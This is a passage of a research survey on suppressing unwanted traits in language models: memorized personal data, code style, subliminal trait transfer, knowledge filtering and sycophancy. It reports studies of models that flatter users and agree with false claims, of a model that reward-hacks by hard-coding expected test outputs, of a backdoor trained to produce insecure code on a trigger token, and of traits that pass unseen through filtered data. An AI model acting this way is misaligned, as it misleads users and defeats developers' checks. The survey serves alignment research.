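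The training program also has to recognize a repeated text to switch on the right neurons. The method tolerated wrong labels in up to 10% of repetitions, but it worked much worse when half were wrong. This would be a problem for personal data, because the same phone number can occur in a web page, a mailing list and a leaked spreadsheet, which would count as three unrelated texts if whole documents were labeled. Developers would have to label the number itself, which they could do only after finding it. Ghosal and colleagues had not yet tested the method against people who actively try to extract text.

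### Blocking exact copies in the output

A filter on the output works without changing the model. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built one that checks every new token. If the token would complete a sequence of ten tokens from the training data, the filter sets its probability to zero and the model chooses another. The list of forbidden sequences takes up only 1.6 gigabytes, compared with about 800 gigabytes for the training data, because it is compressed and leaves out sequences that occur only once.

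The filter stopped exact copies, but models could still change a capital letter, some spacing or a single word and then continue with the memorized text. The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had a filter for long exact matches with public code. When they also counted near-copies in the output of unfiltered models, measured memorization rose, doubling in the worst case. They warn that their similarity measure is imprecise and may count some texts that a human reader wouldn't consider copies.

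A paragraph with one changed word is still essentially the same paragraph, but a phone number with one changed digit belongs to someone else or to nobody. If only the spacing changes, anyone can still call the number. The filter that Ippolito and colleagues tested would also miss many addresses, because an address may be shorter than ten tokens and the experiments covered only sequences that occur at least ten times in the data.

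### Limiting the influence of every example

Every method so far depends on somebody finding the sensitive text or its repetitions. Differential privacy doesn't, because it limits how much the model can learn from any single example. Let D and D′ be two training sets that are the same except for one example, and let S be any set of possible models, such as all the models that print a certain address. Training is differentially private if

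P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. So if a model trained without someone's address has a one in a billion chance of printing it, a model trained with it has at most about a 7.4 in a billion chance, plus δ.

To do this, the training program calculates separately how each example would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, averages all the changes and adds random noise. The noise hides most of the effect of any one example, but a pattern that occurs in thousands of examples can still stand out.

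*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a billion weights that Google trained this way from the start, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data and found no memorization, whereas all the earlier Gemma models they tested had memorized some. But the model was much less capable. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size. The researchers judged it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

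The loss of factual knowledge is hard to avoid because an obscure fact and a private address both depend on a few exact tokens in a few places, and without a detector, training treats both the same way. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had VaultGemma write Wikipedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against the original article. The originals supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although it was released before the original articles existed.

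VaultGemma therefore filled the gaps in what it had learned with false statements, much as a model that has lost one address may write another. In a controlled test with GPT-2 and invented facts, Ramesh and colleagues found that at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times. Differential privacy did less damage when they used it only in fine-tuning an ordinary model. At ε = 8, the share of supported claims on scientific topics fell from 56.1% to 53.5%. However, that approach doesn't protect the people in the pretraining data.

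The guarantee also weakens when a text occurs more than once. With five copies in five training sequences, the effective ε can rise from 2 to 10, and e^ε from 7.4 to about 22,000. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data. Differential privacy should therefore work well for an address on one obscure page and less well for one that its owner put at the bottom of hundreds of mailing-list posts.

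Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for personal details of people with common first names. Two of its 200 answers matched real people. Without the training data, nobody can tell whether the model memorized these details or combined a common name with a likely employer, though the difference may not matter much to the people concerned.

### Why rarity is not enough to predict the outcome

Rarity alone doesn't determine how easily a model memorizes a string or how easily the string can be removed. Ghosal and colleagues showed that random strings and natural sentences that occur equally often aren't equally easy to remove, and Huang and colleagues showed much the same for memorization. Huang's team planted texts from the internet in the training data, along with copies in which the tokens were in random order. All but one of the models they compared memorized longer passages from the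 natural texts than from the scrambled ones.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the network's internals. They trained small classifiers on the attention patterns of Pythia models as the models reproduced memorized text, and compared 54 ways of sorting the texts into types. The sorting that best matched the patterns had only three types: text that the model hadn't memorized, text that it could largely guess from the prompt, and text that it recalled. A separate type for text that occurs only a few times didn't match any distinct pattern.

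According to Huang and colleagues, a model that appears to have memorized a text from one occurrence in pretraining has usually seen near-duplicates or can work the text out from a pattern. This seems to conflict with the leak of addresses that occurred only once in the data, but Huang and colleagues studied long passages. After a single exposure, their largest model could reproduce about 12 tokens of a natural text and 5 of a scrambled one, and an email address is short. Borkar and colleagues also averaged over only 8 sequences at each training step, compared with a thousand or more in pretraining, so each address had far more influence on the weights.

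Many email addresses are also partly predictable. A company usually builds its employees' addresses from their names in a fixed format, so a model that has the name, the company and the format can produce a correct address that was never in its training data. Deleting or unlearning that address would not help. A phone number is much closer to a canary, since the digits don't follow from the name. Phone numbers should therefore be harder to memorize than company addresses that occur equally often, and easier to remove without damage. Researchers could test this by planting both in the same training data.

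## Code style and other properties spread through a whole text

An email address at least consists of characters that someone can mark and delete. Badly formatted code often has no such characters, as in this six-line Python file (two of the lines are blank):

```python
import math

def area(r):
    return math.pi * r ** 2
print(area(2))
```

The program works, but PEP 8 requires two blank lines after a function like this one, so pycodestyle reports an error on the last line, `print(area(2))`. The same line would pass if two blank lines came before it. The correct number of blank lines also depends on where they are. PEP 8 requires the two above `def`, but allows only one between functions inside a class. A detector that saw only the last line couldn't find the error, because it depends on how the lines relate to each other.

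Unlikelihood training would penalize the whole last line, although the only mistake is its first token, `print`, which the model wrote instead of a line break. The penalty would do little to suppress `print`, because many other lines correctly start with it.

In conditional training, the model uses the earlier lines to predict the next one, so it can learn that a "good" line directly after a function is empty. With filtering, it learns the same pattern from the tidier files that remain. Both methods need only a correct label for a line or a file, which is probably why they did better than token penalties on code in the 2023 experiment.

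### Why a model copies the style around it

A programmer who has left out blank lines so far will probably do it again, so a model that predicts code well has to continue untidy code untidily. Suppose half of all files are tidy, with style violations on 2% of their lines, and half are untidy, with violations on 30%. Before seeing any of a file, a model should give a 16% probability to a violation on the first line. If that line has a violation, the file is 94% likely to be untidy, and the probability for the next line rises to 28%. If the first ten lines are clean instead, the probability drops to 3%. Korbak and colleagues mention that, as a result, bad code in a prompt tends to produce more bad code even when the user wants good code.

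Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, had six models solve programming-contest problems, either from scratch or by revising a human solution. They scored how similar the words in each program were to those in the human solution, from 0 to 1. For Python, scores were 0.21 to 0.27 when the models started from scratch and 0.50 to 0.85 when they revised. Models evidently keep much of the code they revise, though this measure can't separate style from content.

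Without code to copy, models default to their own style. The ones Xu and colleagues tested tended to choose longer names than people do and to join words with underscores, as in `max_length`. The researchers also examined 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers and found that the share of Python function names with underscores rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025, although some of the trends they found began before language models were common.

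Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, found something similar in six programming languages. Repositories whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool used longer names in their code and, in several languages, used the already most common naming pattern more often. Newer repositories also differed less from one another than older ones did. But in five of the six languages, projects whose owners were close in the network of collaborators still had more similar naming styles. This similarity could come from models copying the code around them or from people copying their colleagues. The study is observational, and a tool mentioned in a commit message may not have written the code.

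### What filtering throws away

A style filter judges a file only by its layout, but rejecting the file also removes everything else in it. An untidy script may be the only public example of how to read data from some laboratory instrument, and a model can't learn this from neater files. This is the main reason to expect filtering to make a model less capable. The 2023 experiment showed no such loss on HumanEval, but those short exercises need little beyond basic Python, so they would be unlikely to reveal a gap in a model's knowledge of rare libraries.

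Developers could run an automatic formatter over the training files and keep the code, an option they lack with insults. The model would train on fewer untidy files, which might make it worse at working with them, but the training data would still contain all the same algorithms.

### What a formatter can repair

A formatter reads a program into a tree of its parts (a function containing a return statement, for example), discards most of the original spacing and prints the program again according to fixed rules. In the six-line file, it would insert two blank lines. These don't change what the program does, so the repair is safe, and nobody needs to know why the model left them out.

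Constrained decoding applies a rule while the model is writing. It works like a word ban, except that a program updates the list of forbidden tokens at every position. For example, after the line break that ends the `return` line, the model could write another line break or an indented line that continues the function, but not `print`.

A rule can become impossible to satisfy partway through generation. PEP 8 limits lines to 79 characters, and a model that reaches the 78th in the middle of a long name may have no acceptable token left. A formatter works on the finished line, so it can often break the line earlier, for example after a comma.

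### Rules that hold in only one project

Many style rules are precise enough for a program to check but apply to only one project. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,759 rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects. A program could inspect what 989 of these rules covered, and the researchers wrote automatic checkers for 823 of them. Only 12 of the 823 closely resembled a rule in another project. Some rules contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the message accompanying a change, while Flask forbids one. A model can't learn such rules from common coding practice.

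The researchers gave four models 500 programming tasks from these projects. The models solved about four fifths of the tasks but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. In one case, an agent's code passed every test but used `assertTrue` where Django's guidelines require `assertIs`. In the main condition, the researchers told the agents where the rules were and instructed them to consult them. Collecting the rules in a single file raised compliance by only 8.75 percentage points on average, so difficulty finding them explains only part of the failure. About half of the violations occurred before the agent packaged its final changes, for example when it ran tests in the wrong way, and a formatter can't fix these because they leave no trace in the finished code.

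*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,541 changes that coding agents made in 268 real projects with written instructions for agents. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they obeyed some consistently and others practically never. An average compliance rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent will follow a particular rule.

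### Readability and length

No formatter can make code readable, because no set of rules defines readability. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) had to train a detector on 360 pieces of code that experts had rated, using features such as line length and the wording of names. The detector agreed with the experts in 74% to 78% of cases, depending on the number of features.

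According to this detector, code from GPT-5, Claude-4.6 and three other models was more readable than human code in 57% of comparisons on functions from real projects and 51% of those on contest problems. The researchers then took the models' most readable answer to each task and examined 1,000 pairs by hand. When the human code was less readable, the usual reasons were missing comments and inconsistent style. When the model's code was less readable, the most common reason was needless complexity, followed by comments that repeated what the code already showed. Inconsistent style was less common.

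The main faults in code from strong models are thus no longer ones that formatters can repair. Whether the remaining ones count as faults depends partly on the reader, since a comment that is redundant for an expert may help a beginner. Wang et al. (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, found a similar weakness in five earlier models, whose code was at least as readable as programmers' code in 89.5% of cases but at least as concise in only 76.5%.

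Prompts help to a limited extent. Ye and colleagues tried 5,248 prompts with Claude-4.6. Adding a description of the desired style or a list of things to avoid made the code more readable when the prompt otherwise contained only the task. Removing either from a detailed prompt made no detectable difference. Together, the prompt elements explained less than 30% of the variation in readability.

Length is much easier to measure than readability, but the right length is no easier to decide. In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a program that summarizes data files, then asked it to improve the program's readability, maintainability and error handling. He ran 40 sessions with each of four system prompts.

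| System prompt | Average length of first version (tokens) | Tokens added in revision | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 266 | 10% |
| Two short example functions | 2,036 | 268 | 13% |
| Instructions to write minimal code | 1,113 | 175 | 16% |
| Instructions and examples | 759 | 126 | 17% |

Of the 320 programs, 317 passed a simple test, so most of the code in the longest versions wasn't needed to pass it. The examples affected length less than the instructions did. The model seems to have copied the examples' form more than their brevity, since it divided its programs into 4.4 functions on average, compared with 3.2 without a system prompt.

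Bohr concludes that instructions also restrain later growth, while examples don't. This is true of the number of tokens added, but the programs written under instructions grew the most relative to their length. It is unclear which comparison is fairer, because error handling may take about as much code in a short program as in a long one. The instructions also discouraged documentation, and the share of functions and classes with a description fell from nearly all to 38%. Developers who want shorter code may or may not consider that an improvement. The study covers only one model and one task.

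### Traits that no training example shows

A reader can see that a program is long-winded, but in subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data in which no example shows it. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

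Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could carry a trait if their meaning stayed fixed. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to dolphins. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to dolphins. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases written without the dolphin prompt.

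The first student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the second. The researchers then repeated the experiment with sentences that disparage dolphins, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The difference was still 18.1 points. The teacher had softened or reversed the insult in about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, which is unlikely to explain the result.

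The effect varied a lot between animals. With neutral sentences, it was 11.1 points for eagles, less than 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

### Why unrelated text can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's (as described in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, 2026).

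A simplified case shows why. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + δ the teacher's, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On a given input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step changes the student's weights by

Δ = η JᵀJδ

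where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · δ = η ‖Jδ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. The input affects only the size of the overlap. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and what it learns from the same text need not be related to δ.

The theorem is about the weights and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will appear, which is consistent with the uneven results for different animals. It also doesn't directly apply to the paraphrase experiment, where the teacher differed from the student only in its prompt.

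The student may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, prompted teachers to like particular colors, cities or animals, then trained students on the teachers' numbers, Python code and other outputs. When the teacher liked emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" could rise by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite. A developer who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could miss the change.

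Researchers have shown subliminal learning mainly between copies of the same base model. Gisler and colleagues describe the results across different models as mixed, so the effect may matter most to developers who train a model on text generated by its earlier versions.

### Looking for the responsible data

A filter that reads for content has nothing to find in such data. Data attribution works differently, by estimating how much each training example contributes to a given answer. A common formula for the score is

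influence of example z on answer q = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the model's loss on the example z and the answer q, and H corrects for the curvature of the loss. A high score means that training on z also makes q more likely.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three attribution methods on three open models with 1 to 7 billion weights in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). They ranked the teacher's number sequences by influence, trained students on different parts of the ranked data, and asked the students for their favorite animal. Their best method, EK-FAC, approximates the formula above. For one model and a preference for dogs, training on only the top 10% of tokens had as much effect as training on the whole dataset. For the same model and a preference for elephants, the ranking was much less informative.

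Masking single tokens generally worked better than dropping whole sequences. When EK-FAC ranked whole sequences, its results were no better than chance in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The two simpler attribution methods did worse. Attribution also requires the developer to know which answer to ask about.

Masking divergence tokens was the most reliable method overall. These are the points in the text where teachers with different favorite animals would have written different tokens, and they made up only about 10% of the data. A trait that looks to a reader as if it is spread through the whole text can therefore be concentrated in a small part of it, but finding that part requires several teachers.

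Egan and colleagues searched the weights for the trait without knowing what it was. They had one teacher produce datasets for several unrelated tasks and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each. The trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for the tasks vary. They averaged the changes and gave less weight to directions that varied a lot between tasks. When they amplified the direction that remained, the model began to mention the animal in answers about other things. Removing that direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on task performance.

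### Knowledge that sits in identifiable documents

*Deep Ignorance* is nearly the opposite case, because the unwanted text was easy to recognize. The researchers had a language model compile a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The strict version of the filter removed every training document that contained two or more of these terms. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last phase of training to a classifier that judged them in context, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

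On one version of the test, which scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models remained much less knowledgeable about the subject than an unfiltered one. They could still answer questions when the prompt contained the necessary information, so filtering had removed the facts and left the ability to use them.

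The paper suggests that filtering works less well against toxicity than against precise knowledge because precise knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency to behave in a certain way doesn't depend on particular facts. A preference for dolphins learned from paraphrases is an extreme example of such a tendency. Code formatting is also more a tendency than knowledge, yet filtering gave the best formatting in the 2023 experiment. That experiment measured how often violations occurred, but not whether further training on untidy code would bring them back.

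Researchers still disagree about how durable the removal of knowledge is. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the advantage recorded for the filtered models can depend on how their weights are parameterized.

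## Sycophancy: why suppressing agreement does not produce correct answers

One user asks a model to confirm that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and another asks it to confirm that the capital is Sydney. "Yes, that's right" is correct for the first user and sycophantic for the second. The replies are identical, so a developer who looks only at the output can't tell which one to suppress.

Suppose a model begins its reply with "yes" for 95% of users who are right and 40% of users who are wrong (both figures are invented). A developer then lowers the logit of "yes" by a fixed amount b, which changes the odds by the same factor in every conversation:

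new odds of "yes" = old odds × exp(−b)

To lower the agreement rate for mistaken users from 40% to 5%, the penalty has to divide the odds of agreement by about 12.7. For users who are right, the same penalty reduces the odds from 19 to 1.5, so the model confirms only 60% of their correct statements. No value of b lowers one rate without lowering the other.

A penalty that varied with the prompt could avoid discouraging agreement with users who are right, but it would have to depend on whether the user's claim is true. Even then, lowering the probability of "yes" may raise the probability of "It depends" or "Many people think so" instead of "No, it's Canberra".

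A model can also be sycophantic without saying it agrees. In an example from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a user asks for the mechanism by which vaccines cause autism. The model replies that there are "various theories" and that the picture is "complex and still debated". It never agrees with the user, but leaves out the scientific consensus that there is no such link. For similar reasons, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models that process images, has its judge compare the meaning of the whole answer with the truth instead of just matching single words like "no".

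A fair test also needs cases where the user is right. *SWAY* (2026) measures how far a user's stated opinion shifts a model's answers, and notes that a model that always gave the same answer would score almost perfectly on this measure. *SycoBench-600* (2026) therefore measures whether models accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. Across seven assistants, it found that models willing to change their answers did not necessarily change the right ones.

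### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues could distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement using Qwen3-30B's activations, and they also traced how the difference develops across layers. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for the two kinds of agreement are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. At that depth, the network seems to represent only whether the reply agrees with the user. The similarity falls to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rises somewhat from layer 35. Praise has its own direction from about layer 8, and its similarity to both kinds of agreement stays below 0.2.

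The researchers then steered the models along each direction. They divided the change in the targeted behavior by the larger of the changes in the other two, so a ratio of 20 means the targeted behavior changed 20 times as much.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
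| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

The ratios for sycophantic agreement come from experiments that increased it. The researchers had kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly, so it almost never agreed with a wrong claim before steering. To test suppression, they used harder questions about popular misconceptions, where the model agreed with a user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Steering lowered that by 4.5 percentage points and changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 points. The steering was selective, but about nine tenths of the sycophantic agreement remained.

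It is also unclear what the direction represents. By definition, the two kinds of agreement differ in whether the repeated claim is true, and the researchers recorded the activations after the reply. Their sycophancy direction could therefore partly be a direction for false statements. They leave open how it relates to honesty and deception.

### Advice with no right answer

People who ask a chatbot for advice often make no claim that anyone could look up. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has been pretending to be broke and asks whether they are wronging their girlfriend. GPT-4o replied that they weren't, and attributed the deception to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

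Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy using the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image that people want others to have of them. They call a model socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, and they measure four forms of this: validation (reassuring users about their feelings or views), indirectness (giving vague suggestions instead of clear advice), framing (accepting the assumptions in a question), and moral sycophancy (siding with whoever is asking).

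For the first three, the score compares a model with people who answered the same questions:

score = average over all prompts of (label of the model's answer − label of the human answer)

GPT-4o labeled each answer 1 if it showed the behavior and 0 if it didn't, and its labels matched those of human annotators at least 83% of the time. On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of their answers, compared with 22% for people. The models were indirect in 84% of their answers, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

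The moral test uses 1,591 pairs of posts that tell the same conflict from opposite sides. In 48% of the pairs, on average, the models told both parties they weren't in the wrong. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. The test works without anyone knowing who was right, because the two verdicts contradict each other.

Telling the models to be less validating, less indirect and so on "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't make them more discerning. GPT-4o's framing score on the requests for advice fell from 0.34 to −0.58, so it challenged the assumptions in nearly every question. But its validation score rose from 0.56 to 0.71.

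DPO worked better for some forms than for others. The researchers built pairs in which the preferred answer showed the behavior only if the human answer did. They then trained Llama-3-8B on each form separately and on all three together. A score of 0 in the table means the model showed the behavior as often as people did.

| DPO training against | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
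| Nothing (original model) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Validation | −0.12 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Indirectness | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Framing | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| All three | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

This is roughly what the structural hypothesis predicts. A reader can often recognize validation from phrases such as "it's completely normal", but an answer may accept a false assumption simply by not challenging it. But the training pairs could also explain the difference. People accepted the framing of most requests for advice, so many of the framing pairs taught the model to accept it too.

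Two of these models, the one trained on framing and the one trained on all three forms, had a moral sycophancy score of zero. But they gave no verdict on most prompts, and a model that gives no verdict can't side with both parties.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting is a way to fine-tune a model on examples that contain both something useful and an unwanted behavior. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups introduced the method independently in October 2025.

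Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but almost never answered in Spanish without that instruction. They think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

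This is consistent with ordinary training, which pushes less toward tokens that are already likely. If an instruction raises the probability of an unwanted answer's first token from 0.1 to 0.9, the push toward that token falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The model was already likely to produce the answer under that instruction, so it has little left to learn.

Tan and colleagues also used the method against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained the trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The inoculation prompt described an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains "an unusual token". This prompt greatly weakened the trigger, even though it didn't name it. Removing the behavior is enough with a backdoor, because the model's ordinary answer is the one developers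 want.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task. They trained Qwen2-7B on programs that passed a visible test only because the expected result was written into the code. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more programs that also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a hack.

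On reward hacking, the technique produced correct solutions as well as fewer hacks. Perhaps this was easier than correcting a user, because someone who asks for a program already wants one that works. A user who proposes a wrong answer makes the model less likely to give the right one.

Wichers and colleagues also tested sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B on problems about the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two others. The user's answer in the training data was always correct, and the model learned to praise the user and confirm the answer. Most training prompts that asserted the user was right made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers later. The effect depended heavily on wording, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

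Prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but mostly didn't reduce agreement with wrong answers, which fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that the two are separate. The sycophancy score counted only how often the model confirmed a wrong answer, and the arithmetic score came from questions where the user hadn't proposed one, so neither measured whether the model corrected mistaken users.

### What replaces the agreement

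*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined what models do when they stop agreeing. It used a version of the GCD task rebuilt so that models couldn't learn a shortcut. The researchers tried 16 inoculation prompts in each of two positions and repeated the training with four random seeds.

Putting the prompt after the user's message worked best. On average, sycophantic agreement was 20.9 percentage points lower than in models trained without inoculation, and the best single prompt lowered it by 55.3 points. In every condition, however, the models rejected the false claim and gave the correct answer in less than 0.6% of responses, so corrections account for less than 3% of the average drop.

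The paper calls what happened instead behavioral substitution, meaning that another bad response takes the place of the one that training suppressed. Suppose a user claims that the GCD of 48 and 36 is 6, when it is really 12. With invented wording, the forms that the paper lists would look like this:

- The model refuses the task: "I can't help with this problem."
- It gives no usable answer: "Let's look at the numbers 48 and 36."
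- It appears to disagree but keeps the user's answer or reasoning: "Not quite. The GCD is 6."
- It doesn't commit itself: "It could be 6, but other answers are possible."

A test that counts only agreement would score most of these as improvements. Substitution appeared whenever agreement fell by at least 10 points.

Inoculation works by weakening the training pressure toward an unwanted behavior, which suggests why it fails here. Reducing the pressure to confirm the user's answer doesn't train the model to reply "No, it's 12". If every user in the training data is right, the data contains no corrections to learn from. Consistency training, by contrast, gives the model a target answer to produce despite the misleading cue. The model must also be able to do the arithmetic to correct a user, so a low correction rate can reflect weak ability as well as sycophancy.

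The two studies differ on how to choose a prompt. For the GCD task, Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between how strongly a prompt brings out sycophancy before training and how well it inoculates. The ICML study found that the strength of this pre-training effect only weakly predicts how well a prompt inoculates. It concludes that sycophancy is too broad a target and that developers should address its component behaviors separately.

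Even after inoculation, prompts that merely resemble the training instruction can also trigger the unwanted behavior, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything*.

Banning words may also cause substitution. Coetzee, an independent researcher, kept a list of banned praise and hedging phrases while using one family of models for several months. He reports that the praise disappeared but that the model still accepted his premises without checking them and gave way when he corrected it. This is one user's account of his own conversations, so it is only an illustration.

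### How an opinion displaces the correct answer

Models agree with wrong claims even when they would otherwise answer correctly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven fairly small models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, along with a user's opinion that was always wrong. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4% for any model. Agreement was on average 13.6% higher when the user expressed the opinion in the first person than when the user attributed it to someone else.

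*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the question of whether models are swayed by any new claim in a prompt, whether or not it comes from the user. The effect of first-person phrasing in these results suggests that the source matters, but the models also followed other people's opinions.

Wang and colleagues converted the activations after each layer of Llama-3.1-8B into scores for the four answers to see where the user's opinion takes effect. When the prompt contains no opinion, the correct answer starts to score higher than the others around layer 16. When the prompt contains one, the correct answer's lead stays small, and the user's answer overtakes it at about layer 19.

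Copying activations from runs without an opinion into runs with one also lowered Llama's agreement by 36%. But this copying took place at layer 32, the model's last, where the activations nearly contain the finished answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about where in the model the answer goes wrong.

*Not Just RLHF*, another ICML paper from 2026, studied models under pressure from other AI agents that agree on a wrong answer. It traced the harm to layers 14 to 18, where the pressure suppressed features associated with correct reasoning and didn't activate a separate mechanism for sycophancy. If the same is true of a user's opinion, removing a signal for agreement won't restore the reasoning that the opinion disrupted. Adding one agent that argued for the correct answer lowered the rate at which models gave in by 54 to 73 percentage points.

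Few steering experiments measure how often the model returns to the correct answer. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* for seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion, examples with wrong answers, or a wrong answer the model had supposedly given before. For each cue, they steered against the average difference in activations between questions where the model followed the cue and questions where it didn't. They chose a steering strength that preserved at least 90% of the model's correct answers.

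At that strength, steering restored the correct answer in 7% of cases for Llama and 20% for Qwen, and the three other models fell in between. Even the most effective strength for Llama restored it in only 29% of cases. The directions also differed between cues. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer had a cosine similarity of −0.25, even though both cues anchor the model to a wrong option.

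Gupta and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. On the same prompts, the base version of Llama switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested 11 times, and the assistant version did so about 5,950 times. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo showed the same pattern. Qwen's base model switched more often than its assistant version, perhaps because its developers had used assistant models to filter and write some of its pretraining data.

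These counts exaggerate the contrast if base models answer fewer questions correctly, because a model can abandon a correct answer only if it would otherwise have given it. OLMo allows a fairer comparison, since its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Among questions the model could answer, how often it abandoned the correct answer rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

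Preference training may add to sycophancy, but in OLMo most of the susceptibility to misleading cues was present before preference training. This complicates the common explanation that models learn sycophancy from preference data because people prefer to hear that they are right. Cheng and colleagues found only a small difference in how often answers to requests for advice were validating, at 38% of preferred answers and 33% of rejected ones. They found no significant difference in framing.

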